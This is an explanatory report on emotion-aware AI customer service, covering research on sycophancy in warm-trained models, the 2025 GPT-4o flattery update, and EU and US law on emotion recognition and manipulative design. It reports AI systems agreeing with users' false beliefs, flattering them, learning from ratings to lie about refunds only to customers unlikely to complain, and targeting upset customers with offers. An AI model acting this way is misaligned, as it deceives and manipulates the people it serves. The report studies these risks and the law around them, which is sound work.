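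The researchers asked the original and warm models general knowledge and medical questions, along with questions about common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The warm models made 7.4 percentage points more errors on average. The gap depended on what else the user had written:

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models |
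|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 points |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |

For every 1,000 of these questions asked by sad users, the warm models would give about 119 more wrong answers than the originals. Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap.

With one exception, the models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training hadn't made them less capable in general. Retraining alone didn't explain the extra errors either, because models trained on cold, concise versions of the same replies had error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than the original models. Warm replies were also shorter, but allowing for length reduced the gap in error rates only to 7.0 points.

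Ibrahim and colleagues don't know why warmth has this effect. One plausible explanation is that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, so a model that learns warmth from human text may also learn to avoid contradicting people.

### Warm replies to distressed customers

These results are a problem for a support chatbot that adapts to distress, because it would be warmest when customers are upset, which is when accuracy suffers most. Suppose a customer writes that she has just lost her job and thinks she can cancel her contract for free within 30 days. If the limit is really 14 days and the chatbot kindly agrees with her, she could end up paying the cancellation fee. A blunt correction would have been more useful, but she would leave the chat grateful and the mistake would go unnoticed at the time.

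The effect may be weaker in ordinary customer service. Most companies that use Intercom's Fin, for example, will adjust its tone with written instructions rather than retrain a model. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested instructions and found smaller, less consistent losses of accuracy, though one model's performance fell by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs. Angry customers, who worry companies most, didn't widen the accuracy gap. The models answered from memory, whereas a support chatbot can usually look up the company's policy, but that may not stop it from agreeing with a customer who has misread the policy.

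A company could have software establish the facts first and then let the model phrase them kindly. Ibrahim and colleagues' rewriting step worked roughly like this. This approach would still need checks on real support questions, but it seems safer than asking a model to be warm and hoping it stays accurate. Warmth may not even please the customer, since Han, Yin and Zhang found that angry customers were less satisfied with a chatbot that expressed empathy.

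### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The company admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thinks user feedback probably made the problem worse, because it can favour agreeable answers.

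Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' doubts because the other results were good, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to:

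- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when user tests look good
- give more weight to experts' hands-on testing
- let some volunteers try certain updates early
- announce even small changes and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

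This is the best real example of user feedback going wrong on a large scale, but OpenAI published no figures for how much more sycophantic the model became, and called its explanation an early assessment. The company changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

OpenAI noticed the problem within days, partly because the flattery was so obvious. If the model had flattered only 2% of users, most people testing it would have seen nothing unusual, and the company might have taken much longer to react.

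### What a model knows about the user

OpenAI also noticed that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, have since tested the idea on 14 models. They placed a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before a message from that user designed to make the model agree when it shouldn't. Adding the profile increased unwarranted agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. It rose in every model, but by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus compared with 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini.

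A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the extra text alone did not cause the effect. The effect was smaller when a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message. A support chatbot that loads the customer's record immediately before the question may therefore use the riskiest arrangement. However, a list of orders and payments gives a model less to agree with than a description of someone's personality, and the researchers wrote their messages to provoke the problem.

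They also found a way a well-meaning company could train a chatbot to be sycophantic. They asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded a model that would "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". When another AI used criteria like these to grade a small model during training, unjustified agreement was 3.0 points higher on average, and 6.0 points higher for supportiveness, than when the criteria favoured the opposite values.

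The researchers picked these values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values had mixed effects. Even so, a company that uses AI to grade its support chats for empathy should read the grading criteria first.

### Ratings in customer service

The booking and shopping experiments probably apply to customer service better than the therapy-style ones. A customer usually can't see what a support chatbot has done behind the scenes, and often rates it as soon as the chat ends. Real ratings are scarcer than simulated ones, so a chatbot would be slower to learn tricks that work only on some customers. If 2% of customers were vulnerable and 16% of those gave ratings (roughly the share of customers who do at Alibaba), 1,000 chats would include about three rated chats with vulnerable customers. A million chats would include about 3,200, which may be enough for the chatbot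 to learn such tricks.

Unlike researchers who use simulated users, companies can also find out what happened after a conversation. They can wait a week before asking for a rating, or train the chatbot on whether the customer had to contact them again. This would remove most of the reward for lying about a refund, since most customers would notice that the money hadn't arrived and complain.

But some customers never check their bank statements. If complaints are the only penalty, a chatbot with access to the interaction history could learn to lie only to people who rarely complain. Williams and colleagues produced the same kind of targeting with 2% of users, though none of these studies found it in a real support system. The company can prevent it by checking its payment records, which show whether the refund went out even if the customer never asks.

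## The fine against Budapest Bank for analysing callers' emotions

Budapest Bank wanted to find dissatisfied customers who hadn't complained, so it used software that analysed recordings of its service calls, estimated how angry each caller was and listed customers staff might phone back. In February 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined the bank HUF 250 million (about €650,000) because it hadn't told customers about the analysis, had given them no way to refuse it and hadn't properly weighed its effect on them.

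Customers in California have sued over similar software on different grounds, arguing that the outside company that supplies it is illegally listening in on their calls.

### A nightly list of unhappy customers

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, published the Hungarian authority's summary of the case. According to the EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the bank recorded every customer service call. Each night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated each caller's emotional state. It then ranked callers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Employees used the list to choose whom customer service should phone to ask what was wrong. The system kept the results with the recordings for 45 days.

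The authority examined the period from May 2018, when the EU's current privacy law took effect, to September 2021, according to Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022). It had come across the practice while handling another case. Customers didn't know about the practice, so they could hardly have reported it.

DLA Piper's *Record GDPR fine by the Hungarian Data Protection Authority* reports that the bank said it analysed calls to control quality, prevent complaints, stop customers from leaving and make customer service more efficient. The bank also used the results to rate its employees' work, according to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*, so a misread call could count against a service worker too.

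Many customers would welcome a call from a bank that wanted to fix a problem. The software affected only which customers got that call, and both sides gained if the call solved the problem. The published accounts contain no sign that employees used the scores to pressure anyone. The bank received Hungary's largest privacy fine even though its system was opaque rather than manipulative.

### Why "legitimate interest" failed

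The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal ground for using personal data, such as the person's consent. Another ground, legitimate interest, lets a company use the data without consent if it passes a three-step test. The company must have a genuine interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's.

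Budapest Bank relied on its interest in keeping customers and operating efficiently, which are ordinary aims for a bank. In its written assessment, it concluded that analysing callers' emotions was necessary, but it did not seriously consider what the analysis meant for callers. It also assessed its different purposes together, which made it hard to judge whether any one of them justified the analysis.

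In a separate risk assessment, the bank itself identified the processing as high-risk, but the authority found that it had not put its written safeguards into practice. The bank admitted that for years it had given customers neither proper notice nor a way to object, because it had decided that it couldn't. This admission is probably the most damaging fact in the case, since it means the bank knew about the problem and carried on.

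The authority found breaches of these parts of the GDPR:

| Articles | What they require | What the bank did |
|---|---|---|
| 5(1)(a) and 6(1) | Use personal data lawfully, fairly and openly, with a valid legal ground | Relied on a legitimate interest that it hadn't properly weighed |
| 5(1)(b) and 6(4) | Collect data for stated purposes and don't reuse it for incompatible ones | Mentioned quality and complaints in its privacy notice, but not keeping customers |
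| 12(1) and 13 | Tell people clearly what will happen to their data | Told callers nothing of substance about voice analysis |
| 21(1) and 21(2) | Let people object, and always let them stop direct marketing | Had no technical means of handling an objection |
| 24(1), 25(1) and 25(2) | Build protection into the system and use no more data than necessary by default | Identified high risks without taking effective measures against them |

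The list leaves out Article 22, which restricts important decisions that software makes alone, presumably because employees chose whom to phone. It also leaves out Article 9, which gives extra protection to sensitive data such as health records. The authority could therefore penalise emotion analysis under the general rules that apply to any customer database.

Hungary's data protection authority ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions, and to continue processing the calls only if it made that processing comply with the GDPR. A court later upheld the decision, according to *Hungary Trends and Developments* (Liber and Bereczki, 2025).

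The fine was still the highest under the GDPR in Hungary in May 2026, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Hungary* (2026). It was nearly four times the total of all the data protection fines that the authority imposed in 2025. By European standards it was not exceptional, and Enforcement Tracker's *Budapest Bank Zrt* ranks it 216th of 3,051 fines. (Published figures in euros range from about €634,000 to €700,000, because the sources convert the same HUF 250 million differently.)

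### Whether a notice and an opt-out would have been enough

Law firms disagree about how firmly the authority required consent. According to DLA Piper, it stressed that only free and informed consent can justify analysing emotions in a caller's voice. CMS writes that the authority only "hinted" at this and did not find AI analysis of service calls unlawful in itself. The two accounts are compatible if the authority would accept legitimate interest as the legal basis for a keyword search but not for reading emotions. A cautious bank would ask callers for consent before analysing their emotions.

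If companies can rely on legitimate interest at all, they have to tell customers about the analysis in time for them to stop it. CMS points out that a right to object is useless once a short, one-off analysis is over. Budapest Bank's system left more time for objections than software that scores calls live, because several hours could pass between a call and the nightly analysis. The bank could have let callers press a key to refuse, and then removed their recordings from that night's batch.

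An honest notice could also have been short, for example: "Tonight, software will estimate from your voice how angry you are. We may phone you about it. Press 2 to refuse." The bank may have feared that many callers would refuse, but that would have been a good reason to doubt that customers were happy with the arrangement.

Even if the bank had been open with customers about the analysis, it could still have been disproportionate. Liber and Bereczki report that the authority considered it disproportionate to analyse every incoming call, given the risks to customers' rights. A bank can find many unhappy customers simply by asking callers at the end of a call whether their problem is solved and whether they would like a call back.

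The best argument for the software is that most people don't answer such questions, and those who quietly take their money elsewhere may be the ones a bank most needs to hear from. But emotion recognition misses a lot of anger too. A bank could instead search transcripts for plain statements such as "I want to close my account" to identify callers likely to leave without guessing at their feelings. It would still need to give callers proper notice and have a legal ground for the search.

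Consent would also be difficult to rely on, because it is free only if callers can refuse without being worse off, and someone who urgently needs to block a stolen card may agree just to reach a human. The bank would have to give the same service to people who refused. If angry callers refused more often than calm ones, the list would also leave out many of the people the bank wanted to find.

Even with real consent, a customer couldn't tell whether the software had read them correctly. Someone who speaks flatly when furious might be placed at the bottom of the call-back list and never get a call. The authority warned that such systems' results are hard to verify and may be biased. Neither a telephone notice nor the EU's later AI Act, which adds a separate duty to inform people about emotion recognition, helps with that. A bank could do more by letting customers see and correct their score,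 or by using it only to decide whom to call back.

### Wiretapping suits in California

American plaintiffs have relied on a much older law, the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 (CIPA), which prohibits, among other things, tapping a phone line to learn what people are saying. It lets victims claim at least $5,000 per violation without proving harm, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025). A thousand violations would therefore cost at least $5 million, far more than Budapest Bank's fine.

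Section 631, the law's wiretapping section, exempts the parties to a conversation, so a shop doesn't violate it by listening to its customers' calls. The plaintiffs therefore argue that the software vendor is a third party secretly listening to the call. The vendor replies that it is just a tool the shop uses, like a tape recorder.

In October 2023, a Californian named Misael Ambriz sued Google over a call to the phone company Verizon. Google's contact centre software can answer callers, or transcribe a conversation with a human and suggest replies. Google also advertised that the software identifies callers' "sentiment", and the complaint quoted this marketing. But the suit was mainly about Google listening to the call, and a program that only transcribed it could have prompted the same claim.

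In *Ambriz v. Google, LLC* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the complaint because section 631 also exempts phone companies and those acting on their behalf. She allowed Ambriz to try again. The current version of the suit includes calls to Home Depot, Uber and the card company Discover, which can't easily claim to be phone companies.

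On 10 February 2025, the court refused to dismiss an amended complaint. Google had argued that it didn't train its models on the calls unless its business clients agreed. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) explains that the court decided this didn't matter yet, because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Google had the "capability" to use the calls to improve its AI. The court did not find that Google had broken the law. Top Class Actions (2025) notes that the judge had to accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true at that stage.

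Other judges are divided over when a vendor counts as a third party. Under the "extension" test, it must use the calls for its own purposes, while under the "capability" test, being able to do so is enough. In August 2025, Judge Susan Illston chose the capability test in a case about an AI assistant that took orders for Domino's, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025).

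The capability test has a practical advantage because callers can't see the contract in which a vendor promises not to reuse their words. But almost any company that processes calls on its own servers could technically reuse them. The test therefore treats a vendor that keeps its promise much like one that trains its models on every call, and gives vendors little reason to make the promise. The extension test seems fairer, provided that plaintiffs get access to the vendor's records before a court decides what the vendor did with the calls.

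Emotion plays a larger part in a suit against Invoca, whose software analysed calls to AT&T. In November 2025, Judge Hernán Vera let the case proceed because the plaintiffs had sufficiently alleged that Invoca used the calls for its own purposes, according to Bloomberg Law's *AT&T Subscribers Advance Invoca Suit Over Recorded Client Calls* (2025). *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) describes how the allegations included undisclosed sentiment detection.

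Vendors have also won some of these cases. In January 2026, a federal court in Illinois dismissed a suit over RingCentral software that transcribed calls to dental clinics and analysed callers' sentiment. The plaintiff had sued only under the federal wiretap law, which exempts communications providers acting in the ordinary course of business. The court reasoned that AI analysis was a core part of the service RingCentral sold. By that logic, openly making call analysis central to its business makes a vendor safer from such claims, even if callers don't know about the analysis.

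In June 2026, the pizza chain Papa John's and its call centre contractor defeated a claim under another part of the California law, section 632.7, which covers recording calls between certain kinds of telephone. The judge ruled that the internet-connected computers used by the contractor's staff were not telephones of the listed kinds, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026), although a caller would not have noticed the difference.

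### What "this call may be recorded" covers

The argument in *Ambriz* has since moved to consent. In June 2026, Google asked the court to dismiss the third amended complaint, saying that its clients had told callers that outside service providers would record and assist with the calls, and that it strictly requires them to do so (MLex, *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails*, 2026). The plaintiffs answered in August that Google needed consent of its own and couldn't rely on other companies' policies. Google was still seeking dismissal on 10 September 2026, nearly three years after the suit began (MLex, *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case*, 2026).

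*The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a newer case that concerns the wording of the notice. A woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant heard that the call "will be recorded". She alleges that the notice did not mention SoundHound, the AI company whose software answered, or its use of calls to improve its models. Lawyers who advise companies don't fully agree on how much to disclose. Loeb & Loeb recommend a clear message that the call may be monitored or recorded, while Farley and Saladrigas warn that such a message may not be enough if a third party is analysing the call as it happens.

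Even if the plaintiffs win this argument and every company starts naming its vendor, the notice may not mention the mood score. A company could also write its own emotion recognition software and, if it told callers about the recording, would probably face little risk under section 631. Writing its own software would not have helped Budapest Bank, because the GDPR holds a company responsible for how it uses its customers' data, no matter who built the software.

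## European rules on emotion detection and manipulative design

The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell customers when software judges their mood from their voice, but not when it judges their mood from what they type. The Act also bans some manipulative AI, but only if it is likely to cause significant harm.

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would ban manipulative websites and apps more broadly. Even if it passes, a company could probably keep tailoring offers to the frustration in customers' typed messages without telling them in the chat.

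A hypothetical Dutch broadband company has a support chatbot that scores each customer's mood, looks up their record and chooses a reply, sometimes with an offer. At first customers can only type to it, but later the company lets them phone it.

### Reading typed messages

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as AI whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data is personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their face or voice. A chatbot that infers anger from the typed message "I've been offline for nine days and I'm furious" is not an emotion recognition system, because the text of the message is not biometric data.

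The Commission's guidelines on the Act's bans also list software that infers emotions from written text as an example that falls outside the ban on emotion recognition at work, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025).

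Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) reports that, under the guidelines, inferring a worker's emotions from keystrokes counts as emotion recognition. By the same reasoning, the broadband chatbot would be an emotion recognition system if it inferred customers' anger from how fast or unevenly they typed.

According to the Act's preamble, inferring emotions from biometric data is intrusive and often unreliable, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Unreliability is a weak reason for treating voice and text differently, since the models in the Ghent experiment also missed most of the anger in typed messages. Intrusiveness is a better reason, because customers can control their words more easily than their voices.

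Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required developers to design chatbots, including typed ones, so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. "You're chatting with our AI assistant" would be enough, and the company needn't disclose that the assistant has rated the customer as very negative. Goodwin (2025) describes the Act's obligations for most customer service chatbots as minimal.

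Older consumer law prevents the company from making the chatbot its only point of contact, according to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series Topic 2*. But customers have no general right to demand a human during a chat.

### Listening to the caller

When customers phone the chatbot and the company analyses their pitch and pace for signs of anger, this legally counts as emotion recognition. It is allowed, and CMS reports that the guidelines cite call centres tracking customers' emotions by voice as an example outside the workplace ban.

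Since 2 August 2026, however, the broadband company has had to tell callers clearly that the system is operating, no later than when it starts analysing them. "This call may be recorded" wouldn't be enough. The duty falls on the company using the system, so the broadband company can't leave it to its software supplier.

| What the software uses to judge mood | Emotion recognition under the AI Act? | What the Act requires customers to be told |
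|---|---|---|
| The words a customer types | No | That they are dealing with AI |
| The rhythm of their typing | Yes, by the guidelines' reasoning | That, and that emotion recognition is in use |
| A transcript of their call | Probably not | That they are dealing with AI |
| The pitch and pace of their voice | Yes | That, and that emotion recognition is in use |

The third row matters because some products, such as those from Genesys and NICE, score transcripts. A company could therefore avoid the emotion recognition notice by scoring only the transcript and not the caller's tone of voice.

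The preamble excludes software that merely detects a raised voice, unless the company uses the result to infer an emotion. An alert for calls above 70 decibels might therefore be exempt when used to find bad phone lines but not when used to find angry callers. A product's label isn't enough to tell whether it is exempt, because vendors and buyers often use the same language for very different capabilities, as CX Today's *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?* points out.

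Voice chatbots that take in sound directly are harder to classify. They might respond more gently to a shaky voice without producing an emotion score, or without anyone having asked them to. The definition of emotion recognition depends on the system's purpose. A company that advertises its chatbot as sensitive to callers' feelings would have trouble denying that purpose, but one that uses a general-purpose model might have a better case.

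The company must notify callers that its software infers emotions, but it doesn't have to tell them what the software inferred or what the company did as a result. Callers might assume the analysis is for staff training when it actually determines their discount. The "Sponsored" labels in the Princeton book experiment barely changed what people chose, so a notice may not protect callers much either. Callers who are notified can hang up and use the typed chat instead, but the company can score their mood there without a notice.

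### The worker on the same call

If the chatbot passes the caller to a human agent, a stricter rule applies to detecting the agent's emotions. The Act bans AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, the ban covers both virtual and physical workplaces, and employment from recruitment to dismissal.

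The law firm Wiggin reports that the guidelines make one further exception, for call centres that track workers' emotions for training and don't share the results with the people who decide on those workers' assessment or promotion.

Software that scores the tone of a whole call would therefore be risky, because it would analyse the worker along with the customer. The broadband company could record the two voices separately and analyse only the customer's. It might still use the customer's anger to rate the worker, as Budapest Bank did, and the ban doesn't clearly prevent this. A worker could then get a poor rating for taking the angriest calls.

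Under the guidelines, the distinction between text and voice also applies to workers, so the ban does not stop employers from scoring the mood of workers' typed replies. The article containing the ban refers only to inferring emotions, and the guidelines add the requirement for biometric data from the Act's general definition. A court could interpret the ban more broadly.

### Manipulation and significant harm

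The Act also bans AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Three further conditions limit the ban:

- The technique must aim to distort people's behaviour or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It must lead them, or be meant to lead them, to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- It must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

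A separate ban, with the same harm threshold, covers AI that exploits weaknesses due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The list doesn't include anger or tiredness, so a customer who has fallen into poverty after losing her job would have a stronger claim to protection than one exhausted after an hour of troubleshooting.

Suppose the broadband chatbot waits until a customer is most upset, then offers a €20 credit for signing a two-year contract at €35 a month, or €840 in total. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reports that the Commission's examples of banned practices include AI designed to manipulate users into "substantial financial commitments". A commitment of €840 is substantial for some households, but the harm may be much smaller. If the customer could have had the same service for €30 a month, they pay €120 more over the two years,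 which the credit reduces to €100.

If 50,000 customers accept, they lose €5 million in total. The ban mentions harm to groups as well as individuals, and the preamble includes harm that builds up over time, so a regulator could argue that the total loss is significant. The company would reply that nobody had lost more than €100. The guidelines also exclude manipulative systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm from the ban. The AI Act therefore allows some manipulation, although other laws may prohibit it.

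A chatbot that learns from ratings or sales could learn by itself to target upset customers. Because the ban refers to effects, the company couldn't avoid it just by showing that nobody had intended to distort the customers' behaviour. The company could still argue that a technique nobody chose isn't "purposefully" manipulative.

### What the 2026 amendments postponed

The AI Act classes legal uses of emotion recognition as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage the risks, use suitable data, document how the systems work, and make them accurate enough for their purpose. Companies that use these systems will need trained people to oversee them, and will have to tell customers when a system helps make decisions about them.

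These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments passed earlier that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition and most other stand-alone high-risk systems. The amendments didn't delay the duties to tell people when they are interacting with AI and when emotion recognition is being used on them.

For 16 months, the broadband company has to tell callers that software is judging their emotions, but the Act doesn't require the developer to show that it judges them accurately. The delay gives companies time to prepare, but it postpones the accuracy requirement, which is the more useful protection for a caller whose accent the software misreads. The typed chatbot won't have to meet the high-risk rules for emotion recognition even after 2027.

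### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the EU's general law against misleading and aggressive selling. The directive dates from before businesses sold subscriptions and personalised offers online on today's scale. The new law would keep the directive's main rules and add specific ones on digital design, according to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would apply directly in every EU country, instead of through 27 national laws.

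Article 10 would ban any online interface whose design is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or to materially distort their economic behaviour in some other way. The EU already has a similar rule for online platforms such as marketplaces and social networks. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the new rule would cover every business with an online interface, which would include our broadband company. The new rule would not require significant harm, so the company could no longer defend its two-year contract by arguing that each customer lost only €100.

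An annex would ban ten designs outright, including fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The last ban could apply to a chatbot that answers every request to cancel with another offer. The Commission could add more designs to the list without a new law.

Article 5(3) describes who counts as vulnerable when an authority judges whether a practice is unfair. The 2005 directive refers to "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", while the proposal refers to disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A bereavement or a sudden job loss could qualify, but nine days without broadband probably wouldn't, even if the customer was very angry.

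Two articles deal with personalisation based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone. Article 12 would ban profiling for targeted advertising when the company is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor, or when it uses especially sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, if the company is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable.

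The favoured option in the Commission's own impact assessment included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities more generally, but Article 12 does not include this ban, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that a Commission official told journalists personalised advertising remains a lawful business model.

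The omission would matter to a customer who tells the broadband chatbot that she has lost her job and needs longer to pay. If the company used this to charge her more, Article 13 might well apply. If, because of what she said, it showed her an advertisement for a "budget" package with a three-year contract, at the price everyone else pays, Article 12 wouldn't apply, because unemployment isn't in the sensitive category. An authority could still argue that the advertisement was manipulative or exploited her misfortune, but it would have to prove this in each case.

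Neither article would require a company to collect extra data to find out who is vulnerable, and this gives companies a reason not to look. But a duty to identify vulnerable customers might be worse, because it would encourage companies to analyse everyone's emotions.

### Chatbots that can sign contracts

Article 26 would regulate software that can make contracts for consumers without human involvement. It would probably cover the broadband chatbot if the chatbot could renew a customer's contract by itself, but not if it only recommended a package.

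On first use, customers would choose whether to confirm every contract, certain ones, such as those above a maximum price, or none. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a software provider that is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the seller, would have to disclose this and get the customer's confirmation whatever setting they had chosen. The rule seems aimed at assistants that buy from many shops. It is less clear how it would apply to a broadband company's own chatbot, which always has an interest in selling broadband.

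This should protect people better than a label alone, because the software has to stop before it buys. But a customer whom the chatbot has already persuaded may confirm the purchase anyway. Article 26 excludes financial services, so it wouldn't cover a bank's chatbot that arranges a loan.

Article 17 covers features that can encourage excessive use, including some interactions with AI. In most cases, companies would have to let people turn these features off. The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, which could make it easier to challenge a companion app designed to delay users when they try to leave. This provision matters less for support chatbots, since most customers want to leave quickly.

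### Supporters and critics

BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, supports the proposal because it sets clear limits on designs that exploit people's weaknesses. BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026) cites a 2022 Commission study in which 97% of the most popular websites and apps had at least one manipulative design feature, though this figure would not distinguish a mild nudge from a serious trap.

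Digital rights campaigners welcome the ban on manipulative interfaces but think the proposal still leaves too much to consumers. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at European Digital Rights, an association of campaign groups, objects to Article 17's off switch in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* and expects it to become as tiresome as cookie banners. She would prefer companies to be required to keep such features off until people turn them on. Among consultation respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% agreed. The Commission considered switching off attention-maximising features by default but rejected this, partly because it would disrupt business models.

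She also criticises the vulnerability test. Exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how anyone responds to pressure, and companies can detect these states and adapt to them. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) instead welcomes Article 5(3) because it recognises that personal circumstances, and not just age or disability, can make someone vulnerable. The new wording covers more causes of vulnerability than the old one, but a circumstance has to be grave before it counts, which excludes most of the passing moods that customer service software measures.

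Sibony and colleagues also think the proposal's title is misleading, because the proposal covers offline selling too. The present draft lets the Commission update only the digital practices on the list of banned practices, and they want it to be able to update the whole list. Under the draft, banning a new trick that human workers use on the phone might require a change in the law.

Retailers argue that the EU should enforce its existing rules before adding new ones. Three of their associations say the proposal would burden honest companies with complex obligations, while sellers outside the EU ignore the rules already in force (EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026)). According to Goutbeek's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (2025), Apple, Google and TikTok had told the Commission much the same during its consultation. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), a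 think tank with corporate members, warned before the proposal that rules based on vulnerability could clash with the GDPR and the EU's rules for platforms.

The critics and the retailers partly agree about the existing law. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that the law often already prohibits manipulative designs, but says that relying on complex legal assessments to prove unfairness hasn't stopped companies from using them. The Budapest Bank case supports both sides, since general privacy law was enough for a fine but the authority found the practice only by chance. A list of banned designs would make cases quicker to prove, but it wouldn't help regulators discover hidden practices in a company's software.

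### What applies until the new law passes

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet agreed on the proposal and may change it substantially. Goodwin estimated in 2025 that a law could enter into force by late 2027. The proposal gives companies another 12 months to comply, so the rules might apply from late 2028.

Until then, the 2005 directive remains the main protection against unfair selling. It treats a sales practice as aggressive if a company knowingly exploits a customer's serious misfortune to influence their decision and significantly impairs their freedom of choice. A company would struggle to deny knowing about the misfortune if its chatbot had recorded "customer has just lost her job". The AI Act's bans also apply, and the GDPR requires companies to have a legal ground for analysing customers' moods and to explain the analysis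 in a privacy notice.

### What customers still wouldn't be told in the chat

In the earlier example, the broadband chatbot gives a €20 credit to a customer who types in frustration but not to a calm one with the same fault. This isn't emotion recognition under the AI Act, since the software processes only text. Neither customer suffers significant harm. The credit has no conditions, so it is unlikely to count as a manipulative interface under Article 10. Article 13 wouldn't help the calm customer unless she was a minor or vulnerable.

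The company would have to cover the analysis in its privacy notice, which few customers read. If it used the frustration score to set the price of a new contract online, existing consumer law would also require it to say that an automated system had personalised the price. But it wouldn't have to say that it had used the customer's mood to do so, and the consumer-law duty probably wouldn't apply to a goodwill credit on an existing contract.

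A company could also wait until a customer is in a good mood before making an offer. When a customer whose connection has just come back types "thank you so much!", the chatbot could suggest a more expensive package. Software detects gratitude much more reliably than anger, so this may be the more practical form of tailoring. It would probably be legal if the offer was honest and easy to refuse, though an authority might object under Article 10 if the chatbot delayed the repair to make the customer grateful.

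A better disclosure rule would depend on how the company uses the customer's emotion, regardless of whether the software detected it in speech or text. If the company uses a mood score only to move someone up the queue, it could keep that disclosure in its privacy notice. If the score decides an offer, the chatbot could tell the customer, "We're offering you this credit because your messages suggested you were unhappy." Customers who had the same problem but stayed calm wouldn't see that message, so the company would also have to publish the rule or let everyone with that problem ask for the credit.
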